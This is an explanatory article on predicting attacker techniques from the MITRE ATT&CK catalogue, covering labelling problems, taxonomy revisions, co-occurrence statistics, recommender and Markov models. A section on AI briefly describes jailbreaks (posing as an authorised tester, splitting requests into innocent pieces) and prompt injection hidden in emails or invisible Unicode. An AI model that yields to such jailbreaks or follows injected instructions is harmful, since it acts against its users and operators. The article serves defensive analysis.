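# Predicting adversary techniques from public taxonomies, and whether this can anticipate misuse of AI systems

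## What a technique taxonomy records and what can be predicted from it

A technique taxonomy is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use to reach their goals. The best known, MITRE ATT&CK, covers break-ins to computer networks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it and makes it available for free. Security teams use it to describe attacks in a common vocabulary, compare attackers and check which kinds of attack their defences would detect. The catalogue also links techniques to the attackers who used them, so an analyst who has seen part of an attack can use records of past attacks to estimate what the rest probably looked like. The same approach might help to anticipate misuse of AI systems, which similar catalogues now cover. How well it can work depends on what such a catalogue records about attacks and what it misses.

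### How ATT&CK came about and how it fits together

ATT&CK began as a list of attacker behaviour for security exercises. From 2010 MITRE ran FMX, a research environment in a closely monitored part of its own corporate network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. The imitators needed the list to write their scenarios, and the defenders needed it to measure how much they caught. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the project's own account of its design, dates the first version to September 2013 and the public release to May 2015, when it held 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The catalogue covered Windows at first. MITRE added macOS and Linux in 2017 and cloud services in 2019, and built separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems. In February 2026 MITRE set up an independent advisory council to support the catalogue's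 long-term upkeep (MITRE, 2026).

A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and forms a column of the matrix. A technique is a general way of reaching that goal. For example, the tactic Credential Access includes the technique OS Credential Dumping (T1003), which means extracting passwords or their encrypted forms from an operating system. Its sub-techniques are more specific variants, such as reading credentials from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A technique can serve several goals and so appear in several columns. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* points out that Valid Accounts, the use of genuine login details, sits under four tactics.

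A procedure, the level below a sub-technique, is the exact way a particular attacker carried out a technique. Procedures have no ID numbers; ATT&CK's editors list them as examples on the technique's page. A single procedure can carry several labels. Strom and colleagues give the example of a Russian group, APT28, using PowerShell to inject code into LSASS and scrape its memory, which counts as PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory.

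Besides techniques, the taxonomy has entries for groups, software and campaigns. Groups are named attackers, software includes both malware and legitimate tools that attackers use, and campaigns are specific operations over a limited period. Each of these entries is linked to the techniques that analysts have seen it use. Predictions are based on these links because they show which techniques have appeared together.

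Version 20 of ATT&CK came out on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026), its Enterprise matrix, which covers ordinary corporate networks, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 178 groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns. Techniques and sub-techniques together make 706 possible labels, and the 235 groups and campaigns are a small data set for learning to predict that many, even if their profiles are complete.

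The editors want evidence of real use, but they accept evidence of varying strength. Strom and colleagues distinguish behaviour that public sources report in real attacks, behaviour that only private sources report although its existence is public knowledge, and behaviour that probably occurs but that hardly anyone reports. The editors also include some behaviour that no source reports in use, typically published research by red teams (testers who attack a network with its owner's consent), because attackers have adopted such research before. A technique's presence in the matrix therefore does not prove that an attacker has used it. The editors set a higher standard for linking a technique to a group. They require a public source that explains how the group used the technique, and they refuse leaked and classified material.

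The editors also decide how broad each entry should be. Strom and colleagues give two examples. Process Injection, which hides malicious code inside a running program, has its own entry because many groups use it and because its variants share a core that differs from other ways of hiding. The editors filed SQL injection, which feeds commands to a database through a badly written web form, under Exploit Public-Facing Application, together with every other way of exploiting an exposed server. Both decisions are sensible, but they affect any statistics drawn from the matrix. A broad entry accumulates examples faster than a narrow one, and a predictor that names a broad entry is right more often but gives the defender less information.

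### From a break-in to a list of labels

In September 2025 CISA, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published an account of a break-in at a federal agency that it did not name. The attackers got in on 11 July 2024 through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, eleven days after the flaw became public. From that server they moved to a web server and then to a database server. On 24 July they used the same flaw to enter a second GeoServer. They stayed for three weeks, until a suspicious file on the database server set off an alarm that somebody noticed. CISA's analysts wrote technique IDs into the narrative and then gathered them into tables, using version 17 of ATT&CK. Part of the result looks like this:

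| What the attackers did | Label | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned the public server for weaknesses | T1595.002 Active Scanning: Vulnerability Scanning | Reconnaissance |
| Exploited the GeoServer flaw | T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application | Initial Access |
| Uploaded web shells, scripts that accept remote commands | T1505.003 Server Software Component: Web Shell | Persistence |
| Guessed passwords by brute force | T1110 Brute Force | Credential Access |
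| Pinged ranges of internal addresses to find other machines | T1018 Remote System Discovery | Discovery |
| Downloaded further tools | T1105 Ingress Tool Transfer | Command and Control |
| Relayed their traffic through a tool called Stowaway | T1090 Proxy | Command and Control |
| Created user accounts, since deleted | none | none |
| Moved from the web server to the database server | none | none |

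Nine of the 22 entries in the full tables are Discovery techniques, but that share does not measure how much of the attackers' effort went into discovery. They typed short commands such as whoami, ipconfig and netstat, and ATT&CK has a separate technique for what each of these reveals, while the relay that carried their traffic comes under a single entry. Traces of the scanning also happened to survive on disk.

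CISA could not establish how the attackers raised their privileges after taking over the accounts that ran the web services, and it could not recover most of the files on one host. At first its analysts could not read all the logs, because the breached agency had no procedure for giving outsiders access to its log system. The web server also had no protective software to raise an alert.

The tables are inconsistent even in recording what the analysts did see. The narrative describes the move to the database server under the heading Lateral Movement, which is also an ATT&CK tactic, but the move has no ID and no row in the tables. Abuse of BITS, a Windows service for background downloads, appears under Defense Evasion in the text and under Persistence in the table. Both can be right, since a technique may belong to several tactics, but a program that reads only the tables will find only Persistence.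 The attackers tried to exploit an old Linux flaw to gain privileges, and the attempt has the same label as a successful exploit would. The tables also sort the techniques by tactic, which removes most of the order of events.

This careful report by a well-equipped agency still has gaps, which matter when such tables are used to train a predictor. People who train predictors usually take a missing label to mean that the attacker did not use the technique, but it may equally mean that nobody saw the technique, nobody recorded it, or an analyst filed it under another name.

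### Which attacks get written up

Strom and colleagues write that organisations do not publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. ATT&CK's group profiles lean towards advanced persistent threats, the well-resourced and often state-backed groups that pursue a target for months, though the editors also include some criminal groups. When a report names no attacker, as with CISA's, the editors usually cite the attack in the description of a technique but have no group profile in which to record the rest of the intrusion.

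Much of the published record comes from security companies' blogs. A company sees only its own customers, and is presumably more likely to write about a new trick or a notorious group than about another case of password guessing. Strom and colleagues also note that there is far less data on attacks against Linux and macOS than on attacks against Windows. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre within MITRE, has the same problem with its collection of sightings, which are records of techniques that participating companies have observed. It uses a varied set of providers to reduce the bias, but concedes that it can analyse only what vendors hand over. Cyentia, a security research firm, compared 22 major industry sources and found that 36% of ATT&CK's techniques appeared in none of them. Some of those techniques may be rare and others may be hard to detect, but the reports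 alone are not enough to tell which.

The amount written about an attacker also affects which techniques are recorded for it. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) studied software that extracts techniques from text, and found that combining several reports on the same campaign improved coverage of its techniques by about 26% over single reports. For most extraction methods, the gains levelled off after 10 to 15 reports, and few attackers outside the famous ones attract that many. A group with a long list of techniques may be versatile or just well studied, so a predictor that compares group profiles will partly be comparing how much analysts have written about each group.

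### How reliably people and software label

Someone still has to turn the text into labels. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, did this for 83 reports from The DFIR Report, which publishes detailed accounts of intrusions. Two annotators labelled 2,076 sentences using the 211 techniques in ATT&CK version 17.1, ignoring sub-techniques. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. After they relabelled 981 sentences with low agreement, their kappa averaged 0.68, but it was still below their standard of 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques they found. These annotators worked on one problem under one supervisor. Analysts at different companies, who never meet to settle disputes, probably agree less.

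Part of the trouble is that one sentence can describe several techniques. Ryan and colleagues gave two or more labels to 40% of the sentences they labeled. ATT&CK's rules sometimes require this. Strom and colleagues give the example of malware that sends web traffic over port 8088, which should get one label for the web protocol and another for the unusual port. They also warn analysts not to assume the usual port when a report doesn't state one. An annotator who infers details that seem obvious will produce different data from the same report than one who labels only what is written.

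Beginners do considerably worse. *How Hard Is It to Speak ATT&CK?* (Savchenko, 2025), from the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg (FAU), reports on three years of exercises in which computer science students reconstructed attacks from digital traces. They recognised about 80% of what the attackers had done, but misclassified about two thirds of it when they mapped it to techniques. One PowerShell command that lists connected network drives was labelled variously as Network Share Discovery, Network Service Discovery and account discovery. There were only 44 students, and practising analysts should do better. The students mostly saw what had happened but disagreed about what to call it, so the errors arose mainly in the labelling. FAU's *Help us understand how ATT&CK techniques are interpreted in practice* describes a follow-up study with professionals that treats such variation as a normal feature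 of working with ATT&CK rather than as simple error.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense built the *Threat Report ATT&CK Mapper (TRAM)*, a language model trained to find techniques in reports, because the centre considers manual mapping slow and prone to error. TRAM's training data covers only the 50 most common techniques, so it cannot identify most of the techniques in the ATT&CK matrix. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) rechecked the data in *CTI2TTP*, found many labels that the text did not support and many that were missing, and issued a corrected version.

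Results for newer tools vary widely with the set-up. Researchers usually score them with F1, a figure between 0 and 1 that is high only if a tool finds most of the true labels and adds few false ones. Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models, none newer than 2025, and the best scored 0.22. Cheng and colleagues reached 0.87 with GPT-4o by splitting the job into steps: the software breaks a report into single actions, proposes several techniques for each, then keeps only those that both the passage and ATT&CK's official definition support. The same model scored 0.58 when asked to reason through the whole report in one pass. With the other five models they tried, the stepwise method scored between 0.58 and 0.71. The 0.22 and the 0.87 are not directly comparable, because Ryan and colleagues scored single sentences and Cheng and colleagues scored whole reports.

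For prediction, the distribution of the errors matters more than the average. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the method scored 0.92 on techniques found in more than 20 reports and 0.73 on those found in fewer than five. Many techniques are rare. In Ryan and colleagues' data, ten techniques account for about half of all labels, 27 appear exactly once, and 97 of the 211 available never appear. Labels are thus least reliable for the rarest techniques, which are also the ones a defender would be least likely to think of unaided.

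### When the categories move

MITRE issues a new version of ATT&CK every April and October, as its *Version History* shows. Many of the changes are additions. Version 20 has 227 Enterprise techniques, up from 222 in version 19. Other changes rearrange existing content. In the October 2024 release, MITRE reorganised the cloud platforms and removed Azure AD, Office 365 and Google Workspace as categories, according to its *Updates* (2024).

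The largest recent rearrangement came with version 19 on 28 April 2026. Until then, the Defense Evasion tactic had covered every means of avoiding detection. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April announced its split into Stealth, for hiding from defences, and Defense Impairment, for damaging them. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) reports that Stealth kept the old tactic's ID, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112, and that some techniques belong to both.

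Suppose an analyst now charts how often attackers have evaded defences since 2022. If she counts by name, Defense Evasion falls to zero in the spring of 2026 and two new tactics appear. If she counts by ID, TA0005 continues without a break but covers less than before, so the chart shows a decline in evasion that didn't happen.

Some techniques also have new numbers. In its guidance on mapping reports, CISA labels one of the attackers' steps in an intrusion, described in its *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester*, as T1562.001, under Defense Evasion. That is the old number for disabling security tools. Hermes Codex, an unofficial personal site, lists its replacement as T1685. A predictor trained on older reports would keep suggesting T1562.001, and a test on newer reports would count that as an error even though the predicted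 behaviour was correct.

Entries can be converted, most of them easily. According to Hermes Codex, 94% of former Defense Evasion techniques changed only their tactic, so a lookup table can convert them. Where the editors have divided or merged an entry, someone has to go back to the original report and decide again. Companies that use ATT&CK to organise their alarms have to do the same work. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells customers to find and remap the custom rules affected by the split, since its software no longer offers the older labels when they create or edit a rule.

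Revisions also make it hard to count new attacker techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* for version 19 lists Impersonation among the added techniques, though attackers used it before 2026. According to Positive Technologies, the editors created a broader technique called Social Engineering and placed Impersonation beneath it.

### Three prediction tasks

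"Predicting techniques" can mean three tasks. Let *T* be the set of techniques in the taxonomy and *A* the set of techniques an attacker used in one attack.

**Missing-technique prediction** takes the part of *A* that a defender has observed and ranks the other members of *T* by how likely they are to belong to *A* as well. It ignores the order of the techniques. If the agency in CISA's report had found only the web shells, the password guessing and the scanning, a good predictor would rank Ingress Tool Transfer and Proxy near the top, and the agency could look for downloaded tools and relayed traffic. The Technique Inference Engine is a public tool that makes this kind of prediction.

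**Next-step prediction** takes a sequence of techniques *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₖ and estimates the next one, *t*ₖ₊₁. The attackers in the same case exploited GeoServer on 11 July, ran their relay on the web server on 14 July and scanned the internal network extensively from 15 July. Given Exploit Public-Facing Application and then Proxy, the right answer is one of the Discovery techniques. This task needs dated steps, which CISA gives for only some actions. The order of the matrix's columns is a poor substitute for dates, because these attackers returned to Initial Access, an early column, on 24 July, after nearly two weeks of activity inside the network.

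**New-technique forecasting** means predicting a technique that is not in *T*. Version 19 introduced an entry for querying public AI services, which covers attackers who ask chatbots to gather and digest information about a target. A predictor limited to the techniques in version 18 could not have named it, however much data it had. A technique can also be known before the taxonomy includes it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog lists, among the sources for that entry, a Microsoft report from February 2024, published more than two years before the entry appeared. Someone who read threat reports could have predicted that the taxonomy would add the technique without forecasting anything about attackers.

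Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. Ten techniques make up half the labels in the data of Ryan and colleagues, so a program that always recommends the most common techniques will often fill gaps correctly. But it doesn't account for timing, and would give the same answer on the first day of an attack as on the last. A good model of sequences can still only predict known techniques. Forecasting a new one requires knowing which technologies are spreading and what attackers could do with them, and the links between old techniques contain little of that information.

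The labelling problems affect the tasks differently, too. Blanks are the main problem for missing-technique prediction. A program that suggested a Lateral Movement technique for CISA's case would lose points when tested against the tables, even though the attackers did move between servers and CISA says so. The test measures whether the program can guess what analysts listed in the tables. Next-step prediction is affected by the same blanks and also by errors in the order, since a single unseen step can make two actions look consecutive when they weren't.

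### What "technique" means where AI is involved

In attacks on ordinary networks, it is clear enough who the attacker and victim are and what the attacker is doing. When an AI model is involved, people use the word "technique" for three things that have different perpetrators, victims and evidence.

Misuse of an AI system can mean using a model to help carry out a harmful task. ATT&CK's entry on querying public AI services covers this kind of misuse, as does its entry on generating content when an attacker has a model write a fraudulent email in the victim's language. The model's user is the attacker, and the victim is someone else. The model's provider may have a record of the requests, but the traces of the attack are on the victim's systems, and the same party seldom sees both.

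It can also mean a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse. A user might claim to be an authorised security tester, or break a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. Here the user defeats the provider's safeguards, and the evidence is in the conversation. A jailbreak is weak evidence of what the user wants, because someone writing malware and someone merely curious whether the jailbreak works may use the same wording.

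It can also mean an attack by a third party on a system that contains a model. The standard example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email, and so makes the system act against its user or operator. The user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim. MITRE keeps a separate matrix, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

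A prediction about one of these does not carry over to the others. An analyst who correctly predicts that fraudsters will ask for help with phishing emails still won't know which wording will get past a model's refusals, or whether a company's email assistant will follow a hidden instruction. One incident can involve all three, as when someone jailbreaks a model, has it write a phishing email, and hides a command in the email for the recipient's AI assistant.

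A single label can cover both attacks that target AI systems and attacks that do not. Version 19 of ATT&CK added an entry for hiding malicious content in invisible Unicode characters. According to the changelog, some attackers use this method to smuggle code past human reviewers, and others use it to hide prompt injections in emails and documents. Both uses get the same label, so a count of the technique in threat reports does not measure how often attackers targeted AI systems.

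## How techniques are predicted from past reports

When an analyst has found one technique, the simplest way to estimate what else the attacker did is to count which other techniques appear with it in past reports. Other methods compress the same reports into a few numbers per technique, match the attacker against known groups, or estimate which technique tends to follow which. Methods that predict the next technique need data on the order in which techniques were used, which few reports include.

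### Counting which techniques appear together

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 labelled reports and has just found technique A on her network. A occurs in 100 of the reports. Two other techniques, B and C, sometimes occur with it:

| | Technique B | Technique C |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that list it | 330 | 20 |
| Reports that list it together with A | 45 | 12 |
| Probability given A | 0.45 | 0.12 |
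| Probability in any report | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Lift | about 1.4 | 6 |

The probability given A, or conditional probability, is the share of A's reports that also list the other technique, so P(B | A) = 45/100. Lift divides this by the technique's share of all reports:

lift(A, B) = P(B | A) / P(B)

A lift of 1 means that finding A makes B neither more nor less likely. If A and B were unrelated, we would expect them to appear together in about 33 reports, but they appear together in 45. We would expect A and C to appear together in 2 reports by chance, but they do so in 12.

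An analyst who has found A and has time for only one search should look for B, because B is more likely than C to occur with A. But B appears in a third of all attacks, so she would probably have looked for it anyway. Finding A is more informative about C, because it raises C's probability from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 8.

Lift is unreliable when the counts are small. If technique D appears in only one report, and that report also lists A, the pair has a lift of 10, higher than C's. Researchers therefore often ignore combinations that appear fewer than some minimum number of times. This guards against coincidences, but it also removes most of the rare techniques.

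### What the association studies found

Al-Shaer, Spring and Christou (2020), in *Learning the Associations of MITRE ATT&CK Adversarial Techniques*, looked for clusters of techniques that the same attackers use. They took the profiles of 66 groups and 204 pieces of software from ATT&CK in the summer of 2019. For each pair of techniques they computed the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data:

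φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)]

Here n₁₁ is the number of profiles with both techniques, n₀₀ is the number with neither, and the other two terms are the numbers with only one. In the invented example, φ is 0.24 for A with C and 0.09 for A with B, so it ranks C above B, as lift does.

A clustering program then merged the most strongly correlated techniques and kept merging the closest clusters until all the techniques formed one tree. To decide where to cut the tree into clusters, Al-Shaer and her co-authors compared it with 1,000 trees grown from random data. They chose the first cut at which no more than 5% of the random trees had clusters as tight as the real ones. This gave 37 clusters for groups and 61 for software.

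One cluster contains Windows Remote Management, DLL Search Order Hijacking, Data Transfer Limits and Network Share Connection Removal. The researchers interpreted it as an information stealer that runs code remotely, gains privileges, sends data out in small pieces and then disconnects. The profiles contain no dates, so the researchers based that order on their knowledge of the techniques.

By their measure, 78% of the techniques in the group data and 60% in the software data were highly predictable from others in the same cluster. They calculated these figures on the same profiles they used to build the clusters, so the figures measure how well the clusters fit known attackers, not how well they would predict a new attacker's techniques. Rare techniques also inflate such a measure. If two techniques each appear only once, in the same group's profile, φ is 1, the highest possible value.

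A preliminary test for clusters also suggests that the structure is weak. It gave 0.60 for groups and 0.63 for software, on a scale where random data score 0.5 and strongly clustered data approach 1. Six security experts confirmed 93% of the associations, but an expert can find a combination plausible even if it is not common. The associations they doubted involved techniques with few occurrences.

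*Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) used a larger set of 599 profiles, 115 of groups and 484 of malware, to search for rules of the form "if an attacker uses X, it also uses Y". A rule's support is the share of all profiles that contain both techniques, and its confidence is the share of profiles containing X that also contain Y. It found 376 rules with a single technique on each side and 4,670 with more.

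The strongest single-technique rule predicts User Execution, in which a victim opens a malicious file or link, from Phishing with a confidence of 0.95. User Execution appears in about 21% of the profiles, so the lift is about 4.5. The association is real, but an analyst who finds a phishing email would already know to check whether someone opened the attachment.

Six of the ten strongest single-technique rules predict Command and Scripting Interpreter, the running of commands or scripts, which appears in 62% of all profiles. Among profiles that include Phishing, 82% also include it (a confidence of 0.82), but that is only 1.3 times the overall rate (a lift of 1.3).

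Rahman and Williams kept only combinations found in at least 10% of the profiles. These combinations include 33 of the 172 techniques in their data, so the rules cannot predict the other 139.

In both studies, each row of data is a group or a piece of software. A group's profile pools all the techniques analysts have linked to it over the years, and a software profile lists what the program can do. Two techniques can therefore "co-occur" even if nobody used them in the same attack.

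### The Technique Inference Engine's data

MITRE's Technique Inference Engine learns mainly from individual reports, which come closer to describing single attacks. Turner, Carenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Technique Inference Engine*, assembled 6,236 reports with 43,899 technique labels. All but 211 of the reports came from an internal MITRE repository of public threat reports, and most of those 211 came from the TRAM training data. The labels cover 611 of the 637 techniques and sub-techniques in version 15 of ATT&CK. The team added no artificial examples because these might have introduced associations that do not exist (Ross, Cunningham and Sundar, 2024, *Know Your Adversary's Next Move With TIE*).

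The data form a table with a row for each report and a column for each technique. A cell contains a 1 if analysts recorded the technique in that report and is blank otherwise. About 1% of the cells contain a 1. The average report has seven recorded techniques, compared with 22 entries in CISA's tables for the GeoServer break-in. One technique, Command and Scripting Interpreter, appears in 2,069 reports, a third of the total.

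As with CISA's tables, an attacker may have used a technique that a report does not list. Turner and colleagues add that the report's author may have withheld it as sensitive. Online sales records are similarly ambiguous, because a customer who has not bought a book may dislike it or may never have heard of it. Designers of recommender systems call such data implicit feedback.

Turner and colleagues tried two algorithms that neither treat every blank as a firm "no" nor ignore the blanks entirely. If the software treats every blank as a "no", it learns to give low scores to unreported techniques, which are the ones the analyst is looking for. If it ignores the blanks, only 1s remain, and a model that predicts every technique in every attack fits them perfectly.

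### Two ways to learn from blanks

Weighted matrix factorisation gives each report *i* a short list of numbers, *u*ᵢ, and each technique *j* a list of the same length, *v*ⱼ. The score of a technique in a report is the product *u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Training looks for the numbers that make this total as small as possible:

Σ₍recorded₎ (1 − *u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ)² + *w* Σ₍blank₎ (*u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ)² + λ (Σ |*u*ᵢ|² + Σ |*v*ⱼ|²)

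The first sum pulls the scores of recorded techniques towards 1. The second pulls the scores of blanks towards 0, but more weakly, because its weight *w* is small. The last term, which also has a small weight, λ, discourages large numbers that would only fit quirks in the data.

In their tests, Turner and colleagues got the best results when they represented each report and each technique with four numbers and set *w* to 0.001. At that setting, a blank counts a thousandth as much as a recorded technique, so although blanks outnumber recorded techniques by almost 90 to 1, together they carry less than a tenth of the total weight.

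The method can fill gaps because four numbers are too few to reproduce hundreds of cells individually. Reports with similar labels end up with similar numbers. If most reports of a certain kind list a technique, that technique also gets a high score in the few that do not list it.

The software holds the technique numbers fixed and solves for the report numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats, because solving for both sets at once is harder. Turner and colleagues found that 25 rounds were enough.

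Bayesian personalised ranking, the other algorithm, never tries to score a blank as 0. It draws triples consisting of a report *i*, a technique *j* that the report lists and a technique *k* that it does not, and adjusts the numbers so that *j* scores higher than *k*. With *x*ᵢⱼ for the score of *j* in report *i*, and Θ for all the numbers that the model learns, it maximises

Σ ln σ(*x*ᵢⱼ − *x*ᵢₖ) − λ |Θ|²

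where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. If the recorded technique leads by 2 points, the triple costs only 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the cost is 2.13, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. A missing technique may still score well, provided that the recorded ones tend to score better.

The two algorithms performed about equally well. MITRE used weighted matrix factorisation in the public tool, partly because it trained in minutes, while MITRE's own implementation of the other algorithm took hours.

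### From a new set of observations to a ranked list

An analyst who uses the engine enters the techniques she has found. Her case was not in the training data, so it has no numbers yet. The software keeps every *v*ⱼ as it is and solves for one new list *u*, using the same total as before. With *P* for the set of techniques she entered, it finds the *u* that minimises

Σ₍*j* in *P*₎ (1 − *u*·*v*ⱼ)² + *w* Σ₍*j* not in *P*₎ (*u*·*v*ⱼ)² + λ |*u*|²

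That means solving four equations with four unknowns, which a web browser can do in a fraction of a second. The engine then computes *u*·*v*ⱼ for every technique, sorts the results and displays the top 20 by default.

As a smaller invented example, suppose each technique has two numbers instead of four, and training has given Web Shell (1, 0) and Brute Force (0.5, 0.5). When an analyst enters both, the software settles on a list close to (1, 1), because that list gives each of them a score of exactly 1. If Ingress Tool Transfer has the numbers (0.6, 0.3), it scores about 0.9, and if Phishing has (0.2, 0.1), it scores about 0.3. The software would recommend looking for downloaded tools before looking for a phishing email.

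Common techniques tend to get large numbers and therefore high scores in most cases. Turner and colleagues tested a version of the score that reduces this advantage, but it did worse. With the version they adopted, the first 20 suggestions contained a little over 40% of the withheld techniques.

The engine only predicts missing techniques, though Ross and colleagues promote it as a way to learn an adversary's next move. The adversary may have used a high-scoring technique a week before the ones the analyst found.

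### Comparing the attacker with known groups

In *The Attacker Might Also Do Next*, Kuwano, Okuma and colleagues (2023) borrowed another method from online shops, collaborative filtering, which recommends products that similar customers have bought. They treated the 133 groups then in ATT&CK as the customers and techniques as the products. A forerunner, *From product recommendation to cyber-attack prediction* (Polatidis, Pimenidis and colleagues, 2018), compared the vulnerabilities of machines in a maritime supply network to predict where an attacker might go next, but did not use ATT&CK techniques.

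Kuwano and colleagues' program starts with the techniques observed so far and measures how similar that set is to each group's profile:

similarity = 2 × (techniques in common) / (techniques observed + techniques in the group's profile)

The method keeps the 60 groups most similar to the attacker and gives each a weight of 1/(1 − similarity), or 0 if the group has nothing in common with the attacker. For each technique, it adds up the weights of the groups that have used it, divides the total by 60, and recommends the technique if the result is at least 0.17.

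Suppose a defender has observed four techniques, and two groups have each used three of them. One group has 8 techniques in its profile, so its similarity is 0.5 and its weight is 2. The other has 20, so its similarity is 0.25 and its weight is about 1.3. A well-studied group can therefore get less weight just because more of its techniques have been recorded.

The researchers turn the recommendations into a forecast by using the order of the matrix's columns. They discard techniques that belong only to tactics earlier than the latest one observed. This needs no dates, but it assumes that attackers move through the matrix from left to right.

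The GeoServer attackers departed from the column order by running their relay, which belongs to the late column Command and Control, before their extensive scans of the internal network. Once the relay was entered, the program would have discarded the Discovery techniques, including the right answer. Kuwano and colleagues could not have found this problem in their tests, because they entered the techniques from each CISA report in column order.

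### Predicting the next step from sequences

A Markov model predicts an attacker's next technique from the most recent ones. The simplest kind uses only the last technique. If past attackers used Proxy 50 times and followed it with Remote System Discovery 10 of those times, the model gives that step a probability of 0.2. Estimating these probabilities requires records of many past attacks, with the steps listed in the order they happened.

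A prediction based on more of the preceding techniques is more specific but needs far more data. With 200 techniques, there are 40,000 possible ordered pairs and 8 million possible sequences of three. A variable-order Markov model therefore bases each prediction on the longest recent sequence that appears often enough in its data.

Huff, Dale and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a model on Attack Flow, a collection of attacks that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes as sequences. They use it to simulate attackers while another program learns which defences to buy. The probability that technique *x* follows a recent series *h* is

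p(*x* | *h*) = (N(*h*, *x*) + α) / (N(*h*) + α|V|)

N(*h*) counts how often the series occurred with another step after it, N(*h*, *x*) counts how often that step was *x*, and |V| is the number of techniques. The small constant α gives a nonzero probability to techniques that have not yet followed the series. Suppose Exploit Public-Facing Application followed by Proxy occurred four times with another step after it, and that step was Remote System Discovery three times. Without α, the estimated probability of Remote System Discovery is 0.75. With 200 techniques and α at 0.01, it drops to 0.50, and each technique that has never followed the series gets about 0.002.

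A defender first sees alerts, such as a failed login or an unusual connection, and has to infer the techniques behind them. A hidden Markov model can infer these techniques and predict the next one. It combines the probability that one technique follows another with the probability that each technique triggers each kind of alert, and computes the most likely sequence of techniques behind the alerts. It can then predict the next technique from the last one in the sequence. Huff and colleagues cite a model by Choi and colleagues that infers attack sequences from monitoring data in this way. Building such a model requires records of the order of techniques in past attacks and of which technique caused which alert, but threat reports seldom link techniques to alerts.

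### How rarely reports supply the order

Of the 6,236 reports used to build the Technique Inference Engine, only 29 listed their techniques in order. These were the Attack Flow reports available at the time. *AttackSeqBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the Attack Flow collection at no more than 71 reports. A few dozen attacks cannot cover 40,000 possible pairs of techniques, let alone longer sequences, so a Markov model trained on them will often have to predict from how common each technique is.

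Many other reports recount an attack in a way that could let a reader work out the order of the techniques. Rahman, Wroblewski and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Temporal Attack Patterns from Cyberthreat Intelligence Reports*, checked 1,301 sources that ATT&CK cites and kept the 673, about half, that describe an attack step by step. They excluded PDFs and pages that were not in English, so the true share with a usable order may be higher. Extracting the order is slow, however. For the training data, team members read 94 reports and marked which techniques came before others, which ran together and which had no stated relation.

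They then trained software to do the same. The best version scored an F1 of 0.71 when it combined clues in the text, such as "after" and "subsequently", with statistics on which techniques occur together in ATT&CK. Without those statistics, the same program scored 0.40 and no other program scored above 0.51. Much of the order it extracts is therefore guessed from co-occurrence, and a model trained on its output to predict the next technique would partly relearn those associations.

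The program found 124 recurring patterns across 713 reports. The most common kind begins with tricking a user into running malicious code. These patterns show only that one technique came sometime before another, which is not enough for a Markov model because it requires data on which step directly followed which.

Computer logs are a better source for the order of techniques because they have timestamps. Several systems convert logs into sequences of techniques, but the steps of simultaneous attacks on a network remain mixed together. *TGCM* (2026) addresses the problem of separating these attacks, which software must do before it can determine which step followed which.

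### Language models as predictors

Language models can answer questions about an attack without a table of past techniques, because their training text includes a lot of writing about security. Ma and colleagues tested 12 of them on questions drawn from 408 threat reports. In the task on techniques, the model must choose the technique that correctly answers a question about an attack from four options. The wrong options are one from the same tactic as the right answer, one from elsewhere in the same attack, and one from an unrelated tactic.

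The best model answered 71% of the questions correctly from the question alone. When models were also given a summary of the rest of the attack, the best result was 73%. Three security experts scored 71% on a sample of 35 questions. The newest model tested dates from early 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

The test is easier than real prediction because the models choose among four options instead of ranking hundreds, and their training data may have included these public reports. The summary also describes what happened after the missing step, which a defender would not know during an attack. With the summary, the task is therefore closer to missing-technique prediction than to next-step prediction.

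The order is also partly artificial, because another language model extracted the techniques from the reports and the researchers arranged them by tactic. Even so, the tested models often failed to identify incorrect sequences. In yes-or-no questions about whether a step was likely at a given point in an attack, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the true sequences but rejected only 44% of the false ones, in which the researchers had reversed the order or inserted a step that did not belong. A model that accepts most continuations gives a defender little help in choosing where to look.

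### Techniques with no past observations

Twenty-six of the techniques in version 15 of ATT&CK appear in none of the engine's 6,236 reports, so co-occurrence provides no information about them. If technique E never appears in the reports, P(E | A) is 0 for every technique A, and lift is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

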